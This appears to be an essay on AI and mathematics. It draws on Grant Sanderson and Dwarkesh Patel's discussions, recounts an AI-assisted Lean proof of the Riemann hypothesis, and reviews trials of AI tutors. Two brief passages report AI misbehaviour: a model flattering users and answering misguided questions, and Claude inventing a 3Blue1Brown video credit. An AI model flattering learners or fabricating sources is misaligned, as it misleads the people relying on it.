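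Lagrange's work on equations had not produced a solution, and most mathematicians of his day cared more about physics. Around fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots and ordinary arithmetic can solve every degree-five equation. Évariste Galois, a teenager who loved Lagrange's work, then studied the symmetries of an equation's solutions instead of looking for formulas. His approach separates equations that can be solved with roots and arithmetic, such as x⁵ − 2 = 0, from those that can't, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0.

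But Abel had already answered the famous question, and Galois's papers were incomplete and hard to follow. The academy rejected them, and Galois died young in a duel. By Sanderson's rough count, it took another twenty years for Joseph Liouville to see value in the notes, and twenty more for Camille Jordan to turn them into something like modern group theory. Later still, in the twentieth century, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann used groups to anticipate quarks.

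A reward for solving the problem would have gone to Abel, and nobody would have earned one based on expert opinion. Patel called this a hundred-year verification loop. But the story is one extreme case, and Sanderson noted that people saw the value of Einstein's general relativity right away. Patel also wondered whether an AI would find useful concepts anyway, since people invent them because they help with hard problems. That seems likely for concepts that help with the problem at hand, but groups turned out to be useful mostly for other problems.

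As a tentative remedy, Sanderson suggested rewarding an AI for needing only small ideas as well as for solving the problem. He mentioned Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and said he didn't think designing such a reward would be easy. No program can calculate that length for every object. Another problem is that a short program can run through every possible Lean proof until it reaches one that proves a given theorem, so the proof it finds has low complexity even if it fills a million pages. A useful measure would also have to count the work the program does to produce the proof.

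### The person in the box

Patel had wondered for years why models trained on almost everything written made so few discoveries by combining ideas from it. Sanderson suspected the cause was autoregression, which means producing text one piece at a time. He compared it to being locked in a box and handed a slip of paper. You predict what comes next, lose your memory and receive another slip. At the end, someone shows you the essay your predictions have produced, and you think it's awful.

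When a model is working on a problem in one field, its context is full of material from that field, so a jump to another field is an unlikely continuation. Sanderson doubted that raising the temperature alone would fix this. Temperature is a setting that, when raised, makes the model choose less likely words more often.

Each slip also carries everything written so far, which the image leaves out. If a model writes that it should try an idea from probability, that sentence influences every later prediction. Patel thought the training data mattered more than the way a model produces text. Diffusion models refine a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right, but they do not write in a wholly different way. Coding agents had learned to step back and search an entire project because their training rewarded it. He guessed that companies could likewise train models on problems that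 require ideas from two fields, and make the problems harder by removing assumptions. The discoveries since June support Patel's view if the newer models still write one piece at a time, as language models generally do.

Sanderson also thought that AI might gain from dividing knowledge among agents with different expertise. Research institutes bring people together so that they can have chance meetings like Montgomery's with Dyson, and he wondered how to arrange such meetings between agents. As with the snail problem, copies of a model could start from different instructions, and ordinary software could ensure they cover many approaches. Einstein's belief that physics should look the same to every observer led him to relativity, but a team whose members all shared his rejection of randomness in physics might have halted quantum mechanics. The unit-distance problem may also have needed a variety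 of approaches. Patel had the impression that it stayed open so long because most people were trying to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it.

### Proof and explanation

Mathematicians had proofs they didn't understand long before AI. Sanderson's favorite case is forcing, a technique used to show that the usual axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinity lies between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers. The mathematician Timothy Chow opened an expository paper on forcing by comparing the familiar idea of an unsolved research problem with his own idea of an "unsolved expository problem", in which a proof exists but nobody can yet make it clear why the result is true.

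Patel connected this with David Bessis's essay "The Fall of the Theorem Economy". In Patel's summary, credit goes to whoever proves a theorem, although much of the value lies in finding the right definitions. This did little harm while the same person usually did both. If AI proves the theorems, the people who make sense of them afterwards may get no credit.

In *If math is more than proof*, a September guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Sanderson (2026) proposes that academics give credit for "motivated explanations", which explain how anyone would think of an idea. While a proof puts definitions first and contains no false statements, a motivated explanation introduces a definition only when the reader can see what problem it addresses, and it may start with a wrong idea and repair it. He accepts that "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations," but a reader can still ask whether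 it is clear where each new idea came from.

Sanderson cited Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Gowers spent about half his working time for roughly five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, and said that medalists feel freer to take on such work. Sanderson thought it a shame that anyone should need a Fields Medal to feel free to do it.

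In June he told Patel that he used to expect mathematicians to take over his job of explaining, but now suspected that AI would explain better than most people. This is a weakness in the proposal, because credit for explanations could then have the same problem as credit for proofs.

Others at the July congress also wanted to make proof less central to mathematics. Akshay Venkatesh, of the Institute for Advanced Study, compared his research to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem turned out better because it required such dramatic connections between ways of thinking.

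### The proof that came in November

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers a generalized version about a family of related functions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it came as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the right statement, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

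The proof seems to combine connection with sheer effort. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three steps:

- Tools from several parts of number theory put an upper limit, only slightly above √x, on certain sums over primes. The limit holds throughout ranges that start as late as one likes.
- Analysis shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would break this limit, much as the zero at 0.7 would produce waves that are too large.
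- A mirror symmetry pairs any zero on the left of the line with one on the right. Since there are none on the right, they all lie on the line.

The hard part is finding the limit. The proof gets it from chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge had begun by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them new, and Claude suggested making the chains extraordinarily long. Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on first analysis, the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

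Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in the proof. He compares it to the brute-force search of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Zador is not a mathematician, and new concepts could still turn up in code that few people have read. Tao had told Patel in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Sanderson anticipated the result better because his list also included the possibility that an AI would succeed by doing more work.

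His worry about long proofs came true at first. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a written version, which passed 250,000 pages, and called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Experts couldn't understand his short outline either, and one said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. Tao ranked three results announced that day by how well people had digested them and put this one last.

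People have quickly begun to understand the proof, with AI's help. Within two days Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with three AI systems, and a shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation. Neither written account fully proves the key arithmetic bound. Rubinstein's guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove, and Holtz does not derive the bound. Readers can now follow why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why the bound is true.

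Also on 20 November, Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, so for now mathematicians can be more confident in the other proof, even though they cannot read it.

Many responded with both delight and unease. The number theorist behind the blog Persiflage began with "Amazing!" but reminded students that understanding is the goal (Persiflage (2026), *Initial Thoughts on RH*). On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear Jack Thorne speak, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In *Math 2.0* (2026), Tao had already criticized the "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems and argued for using it to sustain mathematical understanding.

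Volunteers are also rewriting the proofs that OpenAI has published. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say in *oai-math-revised* that these proofs are sometimes hard to understand and missing citations. A more serious fault, which even a readable paper can have, is that its written proof differs from the one checked by computer. According to Torres's summary, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this mismatch between OpenAI's written proof of its Navier–Stokes result and the accompanying Lean proof. In such a case the theorem is true, but people may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

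### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). One of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, is closer than the Riemann proof to what Sanderson meant by a new mountain.

The conjecture is about puzzles where each item gets one of k labels. Each rule links two items, and the label of one determines the label the other must have. If some labeling satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one label and following the rules from there. The conjecture states that, for any small ε and a large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some labeling satisfies nearly all the rules (at least a fraction 1 − ε) from those where no labeling satisfies more than a fraction ε. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems,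 which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Its proof settles how well computers can approximate the best solutions to many other problems. One is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known algorithm always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is more than connecting two existing fields. Whether the construction becomes a theory depends on what others build with it, and Galois's case suggests that two months is too soon to tell.

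Sanderson allowed more time for practical uses. In June he said it would be disappointing, and a little surprising, if AI's progress in mathematics brought no economically valuable improvements within five years. He expected them to come from partial differential equations, which engineers use to simulate things like air flowing over a wing, rather than from algebraic number theory, the area closest to the Riemann proof. A mathematician had told him of a group whose ideas let Boeing do more of its testing in simulation, instead of taking planes apart and rebuilding them. As Sanderson remembered it, this saved Boeing billions of dollars, and the company began to fund the group.

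## What can AI do for learners, and what is left for teachers?

Sanderson considers explanation a small part of teaching. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2020, when the pandemic had pushed most classes online, he said it seemed inefficient that different people teach the same algebra lesson millions of times in parallel. He wanted a handful of excellent explanations of each topic online, so that teachers could use class time for the rest of their job, "which is most of it". He suggested that every great teacher pick one topic that year and make the best video they could about it.

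Sanderson doubted that people learn much from watching alone. He described what some call the Feynman effect, in which a lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman makes perfect sense while you listen, but a week later you can't recall what gave you the insight. He thought his own videos might also be "intellectual candy" for anyone who didn't go on to solve problems or rework the ideas. That January, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had advised listeners to look over the exercises at the end of a chapter before reading it, and not to count the chapter as finished until they had worked a couple of them. He called himself hypocritical for saying so, since his videos almost never come with exercises.

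In the same conversation he repeated a claim that people remember about 10% of what they read, 20% of what they hear, 70% of what they actively interact with and 90% of what they teach. He warned that the numbers might be fictional, and they almost certainly are. Versions have circulated among teachers for decades, often as a "learning pyramid", and nobody has traced them to an experiment. The advice to do more exercises doesn't depend on these numbers, which would mean little anyway unless we knew what people had read and how long afterward they were tested.

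Sanderson drew the distinction more sharply in October 2023, when Patel asked whether the best educators should work only online. He said that explanations belong online but that education is different. The word shares a root with "educe", to bring out, and he thought a teacher's job was to bring out what is in the student through projects, well-chosen questions and encouragement. He wanted good teachers to post their lessons online and stay in the classroom, where they spend far more time with each student.

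When Sanderson asks mathematicians how they got started, they often begin with something small that one teacher did. One woman first considered majoring in mathematics after a teacher took her aside and said she was good at it. She later learned that he said this to a lot of students. A graduate student changed his research path because an old professor mistook him for someone else and handed him a problem.

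A careless remark can do the opposite. When Sanderson was in seventh grade, a substitute teacher noticed that he had done none of the exercises, because he was helping his classmates, and told him, "Sometimes music people just aren't math people." He knew the material but was still close to tears. Most of these stories come from people who became mathematicians, so we can't tell from them how often a kind word changes nothing.

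Sanderson also argued that if bad explanations were the main obstacle to learning, books should have removed it long ago. Since the printing press, people who wanted an explanation could usually find one, although he granted that not everyone has a good library. He thought friends who share an interest, or a project that requires the knowledge, do far more for learning. He joked that a high school could plant attractive actors among the students to profess a love of Dickens.

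Sanderson recommended Justin Reich's book *Failure to Disrupt*, a history of educational technology. In his summary, people keep promising that some new way of delivering explanations will transform schools, but each one mainly helps students who were already motivated or ahead. He added that the cause might lie in the students, since whatever holds someone back in an ordinary class may also keep them from using the new tool.

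### From explaining to curating

By June 2026 Sanderson no longer expected AI to leave the explaining to mathematicians. He told Patel this was because people with very original ideas, such as Einstein and Claude Shannon, are often unusually clear writers. If the same ability produces both the ideas and the clarity, a machine that can find a new idea should also be good at explaining it.

The comparison with great scientists is weak evidence that AI will explain things well. Famous papers are a biased sample, because clear writing helps a paper become famous. Galois's papers, for example, were highly original but very hard to follow. AI may still turn out to explain well.

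Even if AI explains well, people still have to decide what to spend their time on. Sanderson had heard someone compare the mathematician of the future to the curator of an art museum. The art already exists, but there is far too much of it, and visitors want someone they trust to show them around. He thought his own job might shift in this direction without changing much. A lot of the work on a video is already deciding what is worth saying, although people assume that most of it goes into the animation.

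Sanderson believed people would want a human curator even if an AI made better choices, because they get interested in things through other people. He compared this to music, where listeners care about the musician's story even if a model can produce a better recording. His claim is about what people prefer, so improvements in AI can't directly refute it. But software already does much of the choosing. In 2023 he had told Patel that YouTube recommends videos based partly on what other people with similar histories have watched. Many of his viewers presumably found him that way and came to trust him afterward.

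Sanderson was more confident about teachers. He called teaching one of the most stable careers of the next fifty years because so much of it is coaching and mentoring, and he expected parents who became richer through AI to spend the money on teaching. He also plans to teach high school for a few years. In 2023 he explained that he worried about forgetting what it is like not to know something, and that he wanted more people with technical skills to spend some time in classrooms.

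### Learning from a language model

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Sanderson compared explanations from language models to Wikipedia. He meant this largely as praise, since a Wikipedia page immediately gives readers information that used to take a long time to find. But Wikipedia's editors insist that every sentence be correct, which makes it hard to start with a slightly wrong idea and then fix it. A single author can do that and also give the reader a reason to care about each step. Sanderson prefers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, where individual experts write the articles.

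Sanderson often finds the references the most useful part of a Wikipedia page, and he uses language models similarly, asking them whom to read. Once, while learning about semiconductors, he asked Claude for a video with good visuals. Its top suggestion was credited to his own channel, 3Blue1Brown, but he had made no such video. The link led to a real video by someone else, and he got more out of watching it than he would have from asking further questions.

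Sanderson has long advised choosing the person before the subject. In *The Hope Diamond*, an interview with Haran (2018), he said that the people around you influence you more than the passions you start with, and that PhD students should choose a program by who will advise them. In 2026 he told college students to choose courses based a little less on their existing interests and more on who teaches each course.

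Patel's experience was partly different. He often pastes a person's writing into a language model, asks it to explain, and prefers the result to the original. Even on a call with an expert, he sometimes wishes he could pause and ask a model about a basic concept. Sanderson replied that the model is then condensing existing work, and that an author first had to explore the subject and decide which parts were interesting.

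In his best study sessions, Patel worked through Steven Strogatz's textbook on chaos with a recorded lecture on one third of his screen, the book on another and a language model on the last. Strogatz had chosen the order of the ideas and the problems that motivate them, and Patel used the model to clear up confusions.

Sanderson and Patel both thought language models are bad at telling students they are asking the wrong question. Patel said a good expert can reply that you are thinking about the topic the wrong way and should ask something else, while a model tends to answer whatever you asked. Sanderson attributed this partly to models' tendency to flatter users. He said the best teachers go further and find a use for the student's own way of thinking. He thought models might also do this in five years, and perhaps do it better.

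The equation e^(πi) = −1, which Sanderson discussed with Fridman in January 2020, shows why this is useful. A student who has learned that powers mean repeated multiplication will ask how to multiply e by itself πi times, and no direct answer will help. Sanderson would rather describe a point that starts at 1 in the complex plane and always moves at right angles to the line joining it to zero, at a speed equal to its distance from zero. The point travels around a circle of radius 1, and its position at time t is e^(it). After time π it has covered half the circumference, so it is at −1. A current model can give this explanation if asked, but the student doesn't know to ask for it.

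Patel also cited a report by Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, and a collaborator. They tried to get language models to write good flashcards for spaced repetition, in which people review material at intervals to remember it. According to Patel, they gave the best commercial model detailed instructions, had models reason before writing, and trained open models with reinforcement learning, but the cards still weren't good.

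Patel thought the difficulty was predicting what a question would bring to mind three months later. For the puzzle about regions in a circle from Sanderson's early video, a card that asks how many regions six points make only tests whether you remember the number 31. To bring back the idea, the card would have to ask why every set of four points matters, in words that still make sense after you have forgotten the video.

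Patel concluded that language models are poor at imagining what is happening in a reader's mind. This didn't surprise Sanderson. He recalled an experiment, which he admitted he might be misremembering, in which people became worse at reading facial expressions after Botox had frozen their own faces. That might mean people normally understand a feeling by copying it, which a language model can't do because it has no face. But the experiment says little about software. Flashcards are also a harsh test, because the writer never hears from the reader, while a tutor can ask a question and adjust to the answer.

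### AI tutors in real classrooms

We can compare these opinions with classroom results from three recent randomized trials. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning, which mostly asks students questions and seldom gives the solution. The other classes continued as usual. For eight weeks, teachers were to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. They introduced the topic, had students work in pairs on a shared device, led a discussion and summed up.

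The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The result is encouraging for a place where qualified teachers are scarce. But the Gemini classes also had paired work and a new lesson format, which the comparison classes did not, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI's explanations.

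It agrees closely with what Sanderson took from *Failure to Disrupt*. The benefit grew by about 0.20 for each standard deviation higher a student started. If the average gain of 0.26 applies to an average student, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one below gained only about 0.06. Google acknowledges that educational technology often widens such gaps and suspects that motivation and reading ability are among the barriers. It also credits the teachers, who planned the lessons and provided what it calls the "relational foundation" for learning.

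*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended short daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, students spent these sessions practicing on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, some of which used practice software without a conversational AI.

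Scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what one would expect from Khan Academy without the AI tutor. One likely reason is that students hardly used the tutor. Nearly all tried it, but in the second year the median student sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

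Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way." Sanderson had noticed something similar in 2020. Friends who build interactive explanations had found that only a small share of visitors experiment with them, and the rest follow what the author had in mind. In another district studied by Stanford researchers, students spent about two minutes a week with an AI tutoring program they were supposed to use for an hour, according to LA School Report.

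Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, reads the Tennessee results more favorably. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he prefers the estimate for a full year of active participation, 0.14 standard deviations. That figure is fair for students who stay in the program, since the lower one also counts those who left as they improved. It is still about half the average effect of human tutoring programs, but the program costs far less, at roughly $15 per student per year. Neither figure separates the effect of the AI from that of the practice problems. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start by itself during practice, so the trial may understate how much the tutor can help now.

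But more use might not solve the problem. Oreopoulos and Low also report on a smaller experiment in which AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but had only a small and uncertain effect on a test a week later. This is what we would expect from Sanderson's Feynman effect. They also cite Bastani and colleagues, who found that high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm.

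Google and the learning platform Eedi ran the third trial in five UK secondary schools. As Oreopoulos and Low describe it, the platform opened a text chat with a tutor whenever a student's answer revealed a misconception, so students didn't have to ask for help. In randomly chosen sessions, an AI drafted the tutor's messages and a human expert checked them before sending. In the others, a human tutored alone. Students did at least as well with the AI's drafts. But the trial was exploratory, with only 165 students, and the platform presented the tutor as human, so the trial doesn't show how students would respond to an AI working openly and unsupervised.

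The results from Sierra Leone and Tennessee support Sanderson's view that access to explanations is seldom enough. The trials provide much less evidence about his prediction for teachers. People still taught the classes in all three, so nobody tested whether an AI could take over the coaching and encouragement. Nobody measured whether a teacher's remark changed what a student went on to study, as happened in his stories. That would take years of follow-up and a way to randomize the relationship between student and teacher, which is much harder than randomizing access to software.

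### Who pays for mathematics?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked what to tell students who love mathematics but wonder whether AI has made it a poor career. "I wouldn't trust any advice that I give," said Sanderson, a YouTuber who sees universities from the outside. He still advised students to find out where the money for a job comes from, what value the job adds for other people, and how the two are connected.

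He thought students rarely ask this because school has rewarded them for clearing one hurdle after another, and a career in mathematics looks like a way to continue. A university may employ a mathematician for prestige or to teach. A government agency may pay because the public believes in basic science. His own income comes from people who watch mathematics as entertainment, and he admitted he found this career by accident.

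He had worried about his influence on such choices before. In 2023 he told Patel that students often credit his videos for their going to graduate school, and that he wasn't sure this was a good thing. He suspected that academic mathematics, finance and computing already attract too many of the people who are good at mathematics. He had suggested that research grants should require mathematicians to spend 10% of their time working with another department, but some mathematicians doubted they would be much use there.

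Patel's example of a less obvious path was Lars Doucet, a game designer who became interested in taxing land. Such a tax requires knowing what land is worth, so Doucet started a company that helps cities estimate it. Sanderson liked the example because the path depended on what one person happened to care about, so nobody could have given it as general advice.

In 2026 Sanderson expected the social role of mathematicians to change less than their daily work. If the public still values basic science, it will need people to judge which questions deserve attention. He also thought more students should consider becoming teachers. His prediction about mathematicians is less certain, though, because he raised the possibility that AI could multiply progress in pure mathematics without producing much of practical use. Mathematicians who had promised applications in their grant proposals would then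 have to explain why none had appeared, and funding agencies might decide they need fewer people to choose the questions.
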